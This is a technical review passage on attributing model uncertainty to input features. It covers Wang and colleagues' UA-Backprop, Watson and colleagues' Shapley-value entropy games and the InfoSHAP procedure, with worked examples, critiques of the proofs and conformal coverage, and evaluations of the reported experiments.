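CLUE and the path method both require an extra generative model and a search for every input. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, describe such methods as computationally demanding and difficult to implement. UA-Backprop, Wang and colleagues' method for classification networks, needs neither. It traces the uncertainty back through the network in three stages, first to the class probabilities, then to the raw class scores (logits), and finally to the pixels.

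The first stage divides the uncertainty among the classes, which is possible because entropy is a sum over classes. If g_j is the probability one sampled network gives class j, and ḡ_j is the average of g_j over all the sampled networks, the class contributes −ḡ_j log ḡ_j to the total uncertainty. The aleatoric part of this contribution is the average of −g_j log g_j over the networks, and the rest is epistemic. For example, suppose every network gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9. The total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, with 0.14 from the 4 and 0.33 from the 9, and all of it is aleatoric because the networks agree.

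In the second stage, each class passes its uncertainty on to the logits ℓ. The fraction that goes from class j to logit i is

$$c_{j\to i} = \frac{\exp(a_{ji}/\tau_1)}{\sum_k \exp(a_{jk}/\tau_1)}, \qquad a_{ji} = \frac{1}{g_j}\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial \ell_i}$$

This is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The temperature τ₁ controls how even the fractions are. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.55 for colour images, which in the example gives shares of 0.09 bits to the logit of the 4 and 0.38 bits to the logit of the 9. With their setting for handwritten digits, 0.08, the shares would be 0.13 and 0.34 bits.

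The third stage computes a map for each logit, showing which pixels influence it. Wang and colleagues mainly used FullGrad, an existing method that combines gradients for the pixels with gradients for the constants inside the network. Another softmax, with temperature τ₂, makes the values in each map positive and sum to 1. To score a pixel, the method multiplies its value in each map by the uncertainty of that map's logit, adds the results, and averages the sum over the networks. If the map for the 4 puts 80 percent of its weight on the top half of the image and the map for the 9 puts 30 percent there, the top half gets 0.19 bits and the bottom half 0.28.

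The scores add up to the total of 0.47 bits because every stage divides the uncertainty into fractions that sum to 1. Any maps, including random ones, would give the same total, so it is not evidence that the pixels receive the right shares. The path method's sum, by contrast, follows from how the entropy changes along the path.

A softmax also never returns zero. If three pixels have influences of 0, 0.02 and 0.04 on a logit and τ₂ is 0.02, the softmax assigns them 9, 24 and 67 percent of the logit's uncertainty. The first pixel gets 9 percent despite having no influence, although Wang and colleagues say their method gives irrelevant features a score of zero.

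### Experiments with UA-Backprop

Wang and colleagues ran a blurring test for epistemic uncertainty with ensembles of five networks on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. For each image, they chose the blur strength that gave the lowest uncertainty, so the reductions are best cases. The average reduction in uncertainty after blurring up to 2 or 5 percent of the pixels was 61 percent for UA-Backprop, 57 percent for FullGrad applied directly to the uncertainty and 54 percent for the plain gradient. In a separate check on two of the datasets, the reduction with random maps was at most 2 percent.

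UA-Backprop has the best average, and integrated gradients along a path from a blurred image came second with 58 percent. But with 5 percent of the pixels blurred, the integrated gradients method was well ahead of UA-Backprop on CIFAR10 (97 against 85 percent) and house numbers (90 against 76 percent).

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate a known source of uncertainty. They replaced a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with the corresponding patch from another image and kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most. They then looked for the square of that size with the highest average score and counted it as correct if its overlap with the replaced patch was more than half of the total area covered by the two squares. UA-Backprop succeeded in 26 percent of cases on average, compared with 23 percent for FullGrad and 11 percent for the plain gradient. A randomly placed square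 would succeed less than 5 percent of the time, so the maps contain information about the location, but they missed the patch in most images.

They also used the maps to retrain networks on small datasets of 500 to 4,000 images. If M is a pixel's score after rescaling, the network gives its region extra weight in proportion to M(1 − M). Average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 51.4 percent, but it also rose to 50.7 percent with maps from integrated gradients. As long as M stays below 0.5, the formula gives the most weight to the regions with the highest uncertainty scores. The gain therefore shows that these regions are useful for classification, but not that they cause the uncertainty.

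UA-Backprop took 0.34 seconds for a handwritten digit, while integration from a blurred image took 3.39 seconds because it needs many passes through the network.

Wang and colleagues require all scores to be positive because, they argue, features are always imperfect and so contribute to uncertainty unless they are irrelevant. But a feature can also reduce uncertainty, as the main object usually did in Chai's photographs. Suppose that, relative to some reference, a smudge on a digit raises the entropy by 0.9 bits and a clear stroke lowers it by 0.5, for a net increase of 0.4. Signed scores can show both effects. Positive scores that add up to 0.4 must understate the smudge's effect, and they make the stroke look either irrelevant or like another source of uncertainty.

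## Shapley values for entropy: the games Watson and colleagues define

Watson and colleagues use Shapley values, which can be positive or negative, to divide a model's uncertainty among its features. The approach needs a value for every subset of the features, but no gradients or reference image. They compare five value functions. Two measure how far a forecast based on partial information is from the full forecast, and three use entropy. A feature can reduce uncertainty under one value function and be irrelevant under another, so the choice of function determines what the scores mean.

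The theory starts by assuming unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the joint distribution of features and outcome. The full forecast p(y | x) is then correct, and so is p(y | x_S), the forecast based only on the features in S.

### Distance from the full forecast

Suppose a weather station reports one of four kinds of weather in binary code. Without any features, all four are equally likely, and the best code uses 2 bits for each. Given today's features, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code for these probabilities uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, or 1.75 bits on average, which is the entropy of the full forecast. If the station keeps the old code, it still uses 2 bits, which is the cross entropy of the two distributions. The extra 0.25 bits is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

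For a true distribution p and a code designed for q, the definitions are

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

The first two value functions apply these to the full forecast and the forecast from S:

$$v_{KL}(S,x) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big), \qquad v_{CE}(S,x) = -H\big(p(y \mid x),\, p(y \mid x_S)\big)$$

The minus signs make the payoff rise as the partial forecast approaches the full one. In the weather example, learning all the features raises v_KL from −0.25 to 0 and v_CE from −2 to −1.75. The two payoffs always differ by the entropy of the full forecast, which is the same for every subset. Shapley values depend only on differences between payoffs, so this constant cancels and both games give identical scores. In either game, the marginal contribution of feature j to the features in S is

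$$\Delta(S,j,x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x_S, x_j)}{p(y \mid x_S)}$$

This is the average increase in log probability when j becomes known, with each outcome weighted by its probability in the full forecast. The scores add up to the KL divergence between the full forecast and the forecast without any features, which is 0.25 bits in the example.

Both games were first used to explain predictions, not uncertainty. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, used the cross-entropy game to find the words and image regions behind a classifier's predictions. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, introduced the KL game because explanations of a single class can make that class look too likely. In their example, a patient has a 55 percent chance of returning to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80 percent if the explanation leaves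 out "denies" from the note "denies chest pain". The KL payoff favours sets of features that give nearly the same forecast as the full record.

Jethani and colleagues tested this by keeping only the features with the highest scores and measuring the log-likelihood of the true labels. On heart recordings, the KL scores did better than a corresponding method that explains only the predicted class (−0.073 against −0.095, where higher is better). On retinal images and hospital notes, the differences were within the margin of error.

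A related method, LossSHAP, uses the log probability of the true outcome as the payoff. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this payoff equals the pointwise mutual information between the outcome and the known features, apart from a constant. Unlike LossSHAP, the cross-entropy game also works on cases without labels, because it averages over all the outcomes in the full forecast instead of using the true one.

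The KL score has a drawback as an explanation of uncertainty. Like R-sens, it combines the change in the prediction with the change in its certainty. Suppose Y has mean X and standard deviation Z, where X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Z is already known to be 2. Whatever value X has, learning it reduces the variance of Y from 5 to 4 and the entropy by 0.16 bits. But the KL contribution of X is only 0.02 bits if X is 0, and 1.32 bits if X is 3, because the mean of the forecast then moves from 0 to 3.

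### Remaining entropy

Watson and colleagues therefore introduce games whose payoff is the entropy itself:

$$v_H(S,x) = H(Y \mid x_S), \qquad v_{IG}(S,x) = -H(Y \mid x_S)$$

The letters IG stand for information gain. The two games give the same scores with opposite signs. A positive score under v_H means that the feature makes the outcome less certain, while a positive score under v_IG means that it makes the outcome more certain. The marginal contribution under v_IG is

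$$\Delta_{IG}(S,j,x) = H(Y \mid x_S) - H(Y \mid x_S, x_j)$$

Watson and colleagues call this the local conditional mutual information because it is defined for one particular value of each feature. The scores under v_IG add up to H(Y) − H(Y | x), the fall in entropy from knowing all the features.

Both v_CE and v_IG average the log probabilities of the partial forecast, but with different weights. The cross-entropy game weights each outcome by its probability in the full forecast, so it penalizes a partial forecast that is confident and wrong. The information-gain game uses the partial forecast's own probabilities, so it measures only how certain that forecast is.

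A forecast can become less certain as it improves. In the example by Watson and colleagues where X is 1 in 80 percent of cases, learning that X is 0 raises the entropy of Y, but the KL divergence treats the same event as a gain:

| | X = 1 (80% of cases) | X = 0 (20% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Y = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Fall in entropy (bits) | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
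| KL divergence from the forecast without X (bits) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Both measures have the same average, the mutual information between X and Y, but they distribute it differently between the two values. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they ask how much information a single stimulus carries. In *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, Bezzi compares four definitions and finds that none has all the desirable properties of mutual information. The KL divergence is the only way to divide mutual information among the stimuli that never gives a negative value. The fall in entropy is the only one that is fully additive, which means the reduction from learning two features equals the reduction from the first plus the further reduction from the second.

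Bezzi illustrates the conflict with a brain cell that fires only when a rat is at one place on a track. Suppose there are six equally likely places, and at the active one the cell fires at any of eight rates with equal probability. The entropy of the cell's response is 1.15 bits when the rat's location is unknown and 3 bits when the rat is known to be at the active place. Measured by reduction in entropy, the active place is therefore the least informative on the track, because learning that the rat is there raises the entropy by 1.85 bits. Measured by KL divergence, it is the most informative, at 2.58 bits against 0.26 for each of the others. KL divergence is suited to studying what the cell encodes, and entropy to studying how predictable its response is.

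The statistician Dennis Lindley discussed the effect in 1956. According to *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021), he wrote that a surprising result may leave us "less sure" than before an experiment, although experiments are informative on average. Gureckis adds that this average is calculated using the observer's own beliefs about what the data will be. If those beliefs are badly wrong, observations can increase uncertainty even on average.

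The same can happen to a trained model. In the table's example, suppose X is 0 in 80 percent of real cases instead of the 20 percent the model assumes. Learning X then raises the model's entropy by 0.08 bits on average. So the rule that no feature can raise entropy on average holds in the ideal theory but not necessarily on new data.

### Entropy before or after averaging

A trained model usually provides the full forecast p(y | x) but not the partial forecasts p(y | x_S). The fifth value function needs only the full one:

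$$v_{H^*}(S,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

Computing it means filling in the missing features many times, taking the entropy of the full forecast each time, and averaging those entropies. The entropy game v_H averages the forecasts first and then takes the entropy of the average. Chai's method and that of Wood and colleagues, which both replace one feature at a time, differ from each other in the same way.

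The example with mean X and standard deviation Z shows what the order changes. Variance makes the arithmetic simpler than entropy does. Let X have variance 1, let Z be 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of X, and suppose that Z is 2 for the input in question. The payoffs are:

| Known features | Variance of Y given only these (as in v_H) | Average noise variance given these (as in v_H*) |
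|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| X | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Z | 5 | 4 |
| X and Z | 4 | 4 |

Without any features, the variance of Y is the average noise variance, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, plus 1 from not knowing X. In the v_H column, learning X lowers the variance by 1 and learning Z raises it by 1.5, in either order, so X scores −1 and Z scores +1.5. In the v_H* column, X scores 0 and Z still scores +1.5.

Both answers for X are correct. Learning X makes the forecast narrower, but the noise in Y is the same at every value of X, so X cannot explain why Y is noisier at this input than at others. A user who wants to know which measurements made the forecast as precise as it is needs v_H, and one who wants to know why the model is less certain than usual needs v_H*.

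The law of total variance separates the two effects. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, use it to explain how certain a program is about the result of a game such as tic-tac-toe. The features are the squares of the board. If o_C is the visible part of the board, O the full board and G the result after a given move, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid o_C) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid O] \,\big|\, o_C\big)}_{\text{observational}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid O) \,\big|\, o_C\big]}_{\text{inherent}}$$

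Observational uncertainty comes from the hidden squares. Inherent uncertainty remains even when the whole board is visible, because the opponent may play at random. In the example with X and Z, the −1 for X is entirely observational and the +1.5 for Z is entirely inherent. Farhadyar and colleagues point out that observational uncertainty is not epistemic in the usual sense, since even a perfectly trained program has it when squares are hidden.

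Watson and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for entropy:

$$v_H(S,x) - v_{H^*}(S,x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid X_{\bar S}, x_S)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big)$$

Here S̄ stands for the missing features, and the divergence is an average over their possible values. The difference is the information that the missing features would still provide about Y. It is never negative, and it is zero when no features are missing.

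Entropy depends on relative changes, so if X is normal and Z is known, learning X lowers the entropy by 0.5 bits when Z is 1 but by only 0.16 bits when Z is 2. Under v_H*, Z's score is +0.5 bits when Z is 2 and −0.5 bits when Z is 1, and X's score is zero in both cases.

The five value functions and the sums of their scores are:

| Value function | Payoff for the features in S | Sum of the scores |
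|---|---|---|
| v_KL | Minus the KL divergence between the full forecast and the forecast from S | KL divergence between the full forecast and the forecast without features |
| v_CE | Minus the cross entropy of the same two forecasts | The same as for v_KL |
| v_IG | Minus the entropy of the forecast from S | $H(Y) - H(Y \mid x)$ |
| v_H | Entropy of the forecast from S | $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y)$ |
| v_H* | Average entropy of the full forecast, given the features in S | $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid X)$ |

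H(Y | X) is the entropy of the full forecast averaged over all inputs. The scores under v_H therefore explain the difference in entropy between this forecast and one made without features, while those under v_H* explain the difference between this input and a typical one. At every input, the two sums differ by H(Y) − H(Y | X), the mutual information between the outcome and all the features together. In the variance example, the sums are 0.5 and 1.5, and the difference of 1 is the variance that X explains.

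The baseline also affects global explanations. If the missing values come from their true distribution given the known features, each feature's average score over the population is zero under v_H*, because inputs with below-average uncertainty offset those with above-average uncertainty. Users therefore have to average the absolute scores to rank features over a dataset. Under v_H, the plain average is meaningful because it measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty, averaged over the orders in which features can become known.

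Watson and colleagues use v_H* in all their experiments because they want to explain entropy rather than information. Later work uses it too, but Koenen and colleagues confusingly write v_H for the function that Watson and colleagues call v_H*.

Koenen and colleagues average entropies because partial forecasts are difficult to compute, but this difficulty seems smaller for classification. Averaging the predicted class probabilities over the filled-in inputs estimates the partial forecast, and v_H* needs the same inputs anyway. Chen and colleagues describe this estimate, with the filled-in values drawn from the whole dataset. Jethani and colleagues instead trained a single extra network, on inputs with randomly hidden features, to forecast from any subset of features. The problem is harder for numerical outcomes, because the entropy of an average of many normal distributions has no simple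 formula.

Some evidence suggests that a network can learn partial forecasts well enough for such games. On tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, Farhadyar and colleagues compared their network's scores with exact Shapley values over all 512 subsets of squares. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for observational uncertainty and 0.69 for inherent uncertainty. Against an opponent that seldom made mistakes, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.85. The observational part, which v_H* leaves out, was harder to estimate in both cases.

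The zero score for X under v_H* also depends on the reference distribution. Koenen and colleagues state that a feature which affects only the mean of a normal forecast gets no credit. This is true if the missing values are drawn independently of the known ones. Suppose instead that they are drawn conditional on the known ones, that X is 1 or −1, and that Z is 2 in 80 percent of cases where X is 1 and in 20 percent where X is −1. At an input with X = 1 and Z = 2, learning X before Z raises the expected noise variance from 2.5 to 3.4, because X helps to predict Z. If Z is already known, learning X adds nothing. X therefore scores 0.45 and Z scores 1.05, although X has no effect on the noise.

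### What a contribution of zero means

Theorem 4.7 in the paper by Watson and colleagues connects the games to conditional independence. Y is conditionally independent of feature j given the features in S if learning j never changes the forecast once those features are known. For v_KL, v_CE, v_IG and v_H, the theorem has three parts:

- Feature j contributes zero to S at every possible input if and only if Y is conditionally independent of j given the features in S.
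- If learning j changes nothing for one particular set of values x_S, its contribution to S at those values is zero.
- The contribution can also be zero at an input where j does matter, but the probability distributions for which this happens have Lebesgue measure zero. Someone who picked the probabilities at random from a continuous range would have no chance of hitting one.

The second part covers cases such as Y = X OR Z, where X contributes nothing once Z is known to be 1.

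Ordinary Shapley values for the mean prediction satisfy only one direction of the first property. If Y is conditionally independent of a feature, the feature contributes zero, but a contribution of zero does not prove independence. For example, if Y has mean X and standard deviation Z, then Z affects the spread of Y but never contributes to the mean. The four games detect this dependence because they use the whole distribution.

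For the exceptions in the third part, Watson and colleagues give an example with two independent fair coins, X and Z, coded as 0 or 1:

$$Y \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.3 + 0.4X - 0.2Z)$$

If both coins are 1, the full forecast gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.5. The forecast without features gives it 0.4, and the forecast from X alone gives it 0.6. When no other feature is known, the contribution of X in the KL game is therefore

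$$0.5\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.5\log\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 0$$

Learning X changes the forecast considerably, but the new forecast is exactly as far from 0.5 as the old one. Watson and colleagues say that similar examples exist for the other games, but this example holds for all four games. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same entropy, 0.97 bits, so X also contributes zero under v_H and v_IG.

Near cancellation doesn't require the coincidence that exact cancellation does. If X raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.62, the entropy would fall by only 0.013 bits, too little to distinguish reliably from zero with a limited sample. Watson and colleagues concede that near violations may be quite common in practice. For a yes-or-no outcome, the entropy games will tend to assign little credit to any feature that turns a moderately likely "no" into a moderately likely "yes".

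The published proof of the third part assumes that features and outcomes have a finite number of possible values, and one of its steps is wrong. Watson and colleagues replace the log ratios in the KL contribution with plain differences between probabilities, and assume that the two weighted sums are zero in the same cases. This fails, for example, when the full forecast is 0.5 and learning j changes the partial forecast from 0.5 to 0.6. The weighted differences add up to 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0, while the weighted log ratios add up to −0.03 bits.

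The result still holds. If all the probabilities are positive, each contribution is an analytic function of them, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns single contributions, whereas users see Shapley values, which average over many of them. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging can "muddy the waters somewhat". In the coin example, X contributes nothing to the entropy when it comes first, but if Z is already known to be 1, X raises the entropy from 0.88 to 1 bit. Its Shapley value under v_H is the average of the two contributions, +0.06 bits, and users cannot tell from it that one contribution is zero, or which one.

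Averaging is still useful for features that matter only in combination, such as the word "not" in "not heartwarming", which Chen and colleagues take from a film review. But opposite contributions can also cancel in the average. Let X and Z again be fair coins, and let Y be 1 with probability (X + Z)/3. Suppose both coins are 1:

| Known features | Probability that Y = 1 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
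| None | 1/3 | 0.92 |
| X only, or Z only | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| X and Z | 2/3 | 0.92 |

Learning the outcome of either coin first raises the entropy by 0.08 bits, and then learning the other lowers it by the same amount. Both Shapley values under v_H are therefore zero, even though learning both outcomes doubles the probability that Y is 1. Under the KL game, each coin's Shapley value is 0.17 bits.

A nonzero score can be misleading too. Suppose Y equals a fair coin flip X₁, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Y is conditionally independent of X₂ given X₁. But X₂ removes the whole bit of entropy when it is added first, so each feature gets a score of −0.5 bits under v_H. A duplicate sensor would therefore get half the credit even if the model doesn't need it.

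The theorem also does not cover v_H*, the value function used in the experiments, and neither direction of its first part holds for v_H*. When Y has mean X and standard deviation Z, and X and Z are independent, X contributes zero to v_H* at every input although Y depends on X. The other direction can fail too. Suppose X and Z are independent fair coins, and Y equals Z if X is 1 and a separate fair coin toss if X is 0. Y is 1 half the time whatever X is, so X and Y are independent when Z is unknown. But the full forecast is certain when X is 1 and has an entropy of 1 bit when X is 0. Learning that X is 1 therefore lowers v_H* from 0.5 bits to 0, while v_H stays at 1 bit.

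Under v_H*, a feature contributes zero if learning its value leaves the expected uncertainty of the full forecast unchanged. This helps identify which features make some inputs noisier than others, but a zero score does not mean that the model can do without the feature. In the variance example, X scores zero, but dropping it from the model would increase the variance of every forecast by 1.

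## Estimating entropy attributions and testing them on data

The theory of entropy games assumes perfect knowledge of the data and unlimited computing power, which users don't have. Watson and colleagues therefore also give a practical procedure, which later papers call InfoSHAP. It uses a trained model and a finite dataset to estimate Shapley values for v_H*, the average entropy of the full forecast.

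### The procedure

InfoSHAP has five steps:

1. Choose the uncertainty estimator h. For a classifier, this is usually the entropy of the predicted class probabilities.
2. To explain only one kind of uncertainty, split h with an ensemble, such as the trees of a random forest or repeated passes through a network with dropout.
3. Choose the reference distribution that supplies values for unknown features.
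4. Sample subsets of the features. For each subset, keep the known values, fill in the others several times, and average h over the completed inputs.
5. Do the same with the feature of interest added to each subset, and average the changes with the Shapley weights.

Suppose a network's epistemic uncertainty about a patient is 0.30 bits. Replacing the patient's age with the ages of four other patients in turn gives 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10 bits, which average 0.10. Age therefore contributes +0.20 bits when all the other features are known. Age's Shapley value averages this contribution with those it makes when fewer of the other features are known.

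The usual objection to Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. With 40 features, there are about 550 billion subsets that a given feature could join. The weights on these subsets are very uneven. Each subset size from 0 to 39 gets 1/40 of the total weight, whether there is one subset of that size or 69 billion. The ten smallest and ten largest sizes therefore carry half of the weight, although they make up only 0.1 percent of the subsets.

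That is still almost 600 million subsets, and covering 90 percent of the weight would take more than half of all the subsets. Watson and colleagues therefore draw subsets at random, in pairs, which reduces the sampling error. They also cite a result that, under some conditions, the number of sampled subsets needs to grow only in proportion to the number of data points.

For many common kinds of model, exact Shapley values are #P-hard even if the features are independent, which means that computing them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a fast way to do that. Splitting the uncertainty takes more computation still. With 50 dropout passes per input, 100 fill-ins per subset and 1,000 subsets, one explanation takes 5 million passes through the network.

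### Regression needs a second model

Many regression models return a single number rather than a predictive distribution, so the entropy h can't be computed from their output. For these models, Watson and colleagues fit two models. The first predicts the outcome, and the second uses the same features to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared error. InfoSHAP then explains the second model.

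The logarithm makes the scores easy to convert into entropy. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the expected log squared error is log σ² − 1.27, and the entropy is ½ log σ² plus another constant. Both constants cancel in the Shapley values, so a score of 0.8 for the log squared error corresponds to 0.4 nats of entropy.

But the second model learns from the first model's errors, whatever their cause. Suppose Y is X² plus a little noise that is the same everywhere, and X is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the first model can only fit a straight line, the best one is flat at 1/3. It misses by 0.67 at X = 1, by 0.33 at X = 0, and by almost nothing at X = 0.58. The second model will learn that the errors depend on X, and X will appear as a source of noise in InfoSHAP's results. If the first model overfits instead, its errors on the training data will understate the noise. Computing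 the errors on held-out data corrects this underestimate, but it doesn't remove errors caused by a poor fit.

### How far "model-agnostic" holds

Watson and colleagues describe their approach as fully model-agnostic. This is true of the definition, which needs only the values of h, but splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts also requires the forecasts of the individual ensemble members. If a commercial system returns only averaged probabilities, a user can explain its total entropy but not the two parts.

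Most of the experiments also use algorithms built for particular kinds of model, TreeSHAP for boosted decision trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks. Only a small simulation with four features compares ways of filling in values that would work with any model, so the experiments don't show how accurate or slow the general version would be on images or text.

### Results judged by eye

For the image experiment, Watson and colleagues trained networks to tell apart handwritten digits that people often confuse (1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9). They used 50 dropout passes to split the entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts, then coloured each pixel by its score. The upper loop of a 9 and the downward hook of a 7 reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle of an 8 and its small bottom loop increased it. The aleatoric maps were more mixed.

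These maps look sensible, but with only two classes they add little to an ordinary explanation of the prediction. A single probability then determines the total entropy, so any pixel that makes the predicted digit more likely also makes the network more certain. In an appendix, Watson and colleagues included ordinary SHAP maps and found that the two kinds of map were closely associated for digit pairs, but the relationship was less clear with all ten digits.

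The text experiment applied a pretrained language model to film reviews and coloured the words of two reviews that the model was unsure about. In one, the uncertainty came from a sentence in which the reviewer says the film is not great cinema but was entertaining. In the other, it came from several places, including the phrases "laughing and crying" and "liar liar", the second of which may just be a film title. Two reviews are too few to tell whether the scores usually pick out ambiguous wording.

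A third experiment used four small datasets from the UCI repository, on breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals (Ionosphere) and sonar. For each dataset, Watson and colleagues trained 50 boosted trees on 80 percent of the cases, then added a little random noise to one randomly chosen feature in the remaining 20 percent. The altered values rarely fell outside the range of the training data. In plots of the scores before and after this change, the altered feature stood out with large positive or negative scores.

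Watson and colleagues show results for one altered feature per dataset and don't compare InfoSHAP with another method. The plots suggest that InfoSHAP can trace a shift in the data to its source, but they don't show how reliably. Since the altered feature was known, Watson and colleagues could have calculated a success rate by repeating the experiment for every feature and counting how often the altered feature's attribution changed most.

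### Tests with known answers

In the simulation with four features, the outcome is normally distributed, and both its mean and the logarithm of its variance are sums of the features with plus or minus signs. The correct Shapley values can therefore be calculated from a formula. Watson and colleagues used every subset of the features and measured the average error of five ways of filling in unknown values, over 50 repetitions. No method was always best, but most approached the correct scores as the sample grew. When neighbouring features were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation tended to do better.

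The largest test adapts a standard benchmark by Jerome Friedman. It has ten independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first five determine a quantity

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_1X_2) + 20(X_3-0.5)^2 + 10X_4 + 5X_5 + \varepsilon$$

which Watson and colleagues rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The outcome Z has a mean given by the same formula with X₆ to X₁₀ in place of X₁ to X₅, and its noise has the rescaled Y as its standard deviation. So five features affect only the noise, and the other five affect only the mean. Two models of 100 boosted trees each, one for the mean and one for the squared errors, learned from 2,000 cases. The table shows the ranges that contain the middle 90 percent of the scores for four of the features:

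| Feature | True effect | Scores for the mean | Scores for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ | Noise only | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.30 |
| X₄ | Noise only | −0.09 to 0.10 | −0.48 to 1.03 |
| X₆ | Mean only | −4.31 to 2.20 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| X₉ | Mean only | −4.59 to 4.13 | −0.05 to 0.13 |

InfoSHAP clearly separates the features that affect the noise from those that don't. The narrowest range of noise scores in the first group is 0.53, for X₃, and the widest in the second is 0.18, for X₉. The units of these scores are unclear, because the main text describes a model of log squared errors and the appendix with these figures describes one of squared errors. The true variance never exceeds 1, so a contribution of 1.03 makes more sense on the logarithmic scale.

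In a harder version of the test, Watson and colleagues used 5,000 cases, deleted up to half of the feature values at random, and ranked the features by the size of their noise scores. With half the values missing, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.682. The AUC is the probability that a feature which affects the noise ranks above one that doesn't, and guessing would give 0.5. The test included no other ranking method, so it is hard to say whether 0.682 is good for data this incomplete.

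### What the conformal interval covers

The ranges in the table come from a method with a statistical guarantee. Watson and colleagues split n cases into two halves, fit the model on one half, and compute a feature's scores on the other. They sort these m = n/2 scores and take as endpoints the scores with the ranks

$$\ell_{\text{lo}} = \Big\lceil (m+1)\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big\rceil, \qquad \ell_{\text{hi}} = \Big\lceil (m+1)\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)\Big\rceil$$

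where the brackets mean rounding up. Theorem 5.1 states that the feature's score for a new case falls between them with a probability of at least 1 − α. The argument is borrowed from conformal prediction, a family of methods that make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any position among theirs.

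The published formula gives slightly less coverage than intended. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.1, the endpoints are the 51st and 951st scores. A new score has 1,001 possible positions, and 900 of them lie between these endpoints, so the coverage is 89.9 percent rather than 90. Rounding the lower rank down instead of up corrects this. The difference is too small to show in the Friedman test, where the average coverage over 50 repetitions was between 0.895 and 0.904 for every feature and both models.

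This interval describes the scores that InfoSHAP will compute for new cases. It doesn't measure how close those scores are to the correct ones, so it isn't an error bar. X₆ doesn't affect the noise and is independent of the features that do, so its correct noise score is always zero. The interval from −0.04 to 0.06 covers about 90 percent of its computed scores, but any nonzero score is an error. Errors in h, the filled-in values and the sampling of subsets don't affect the coverage, because they affect old and new scores alike, and even scores drawn at random would have 90 percent coverage.

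Only the interval's width helps to identify irrelevant features, and the user has to decide what counts as narrow. Whether the interval includes zero is uninformative, because a feature's scores under v_H* average about zero over a dataset. All 20 intervals in the experiment include zero, even those of the features that matter most. Watson and colleagues call a narrow interval around zero necessary but not sufficient evidence that a feature is uninformative.

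The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases come from a different source than the old ones, as in the experiment with altered features. Scores outside the interval could then serve as a warning, which Watson and colleagues suggest using to detect outliers.

### What to put in place of an unknown feature

Researchers disagree about which reference distribution to use for Shapley values, including those in InfoSHAP. Some draw the missing values independently of the known ones (the marginal approach). Others draw them from cases that resemble the input in its known features (the conditional approach), and still others want the values to follow the known causal structure. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user because they think each approach makes sense in some settings.

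A two-feature version of their simulation shows how the marginal and conditional approaches differ. Let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the log variance of the outcome be X₁ + X₂. The entropy at an input then differs from the average by ½(X₁ + X₂) nats. At X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 0, the marginal approach gives X₁ a score of 1 and X₂ a score of 0, which matches the formula term by term. The conditional approach gives them 1.25 and −0.25. Once X₁ is known to be 2, the expected value of X₂ is 1, so learning that X₂ is actually 0 lowers the expected entropy and makes its score negative.

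The marginal scores show which features h responds to, which is what an engineer checking a model needs to know. Someone deciding which measurement to take needs the conditional scores, because they show what each value reveals about the uncertainty, including what it reveals through other features. The simulation cannot settle the dispute over which scores to use, because its correct answers take the correlations into account and methods that ignore them were bound to do worse.

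The marginal approach also has a problem specific to uncertainty, because models are often least certain about input combinations that never occur. For the two sensors that always agree, drawing values independently gives a baseline of 0.6 bits, although the prediction for every real input has an entropy of 0.2 bits. Each sensor therefore gets a score of −0.2, while the conditional approach gives both zero. Watson and colleagues advise caution when filled-in values force a model to extrapolate, and report that no sampling method is best for all data and models.

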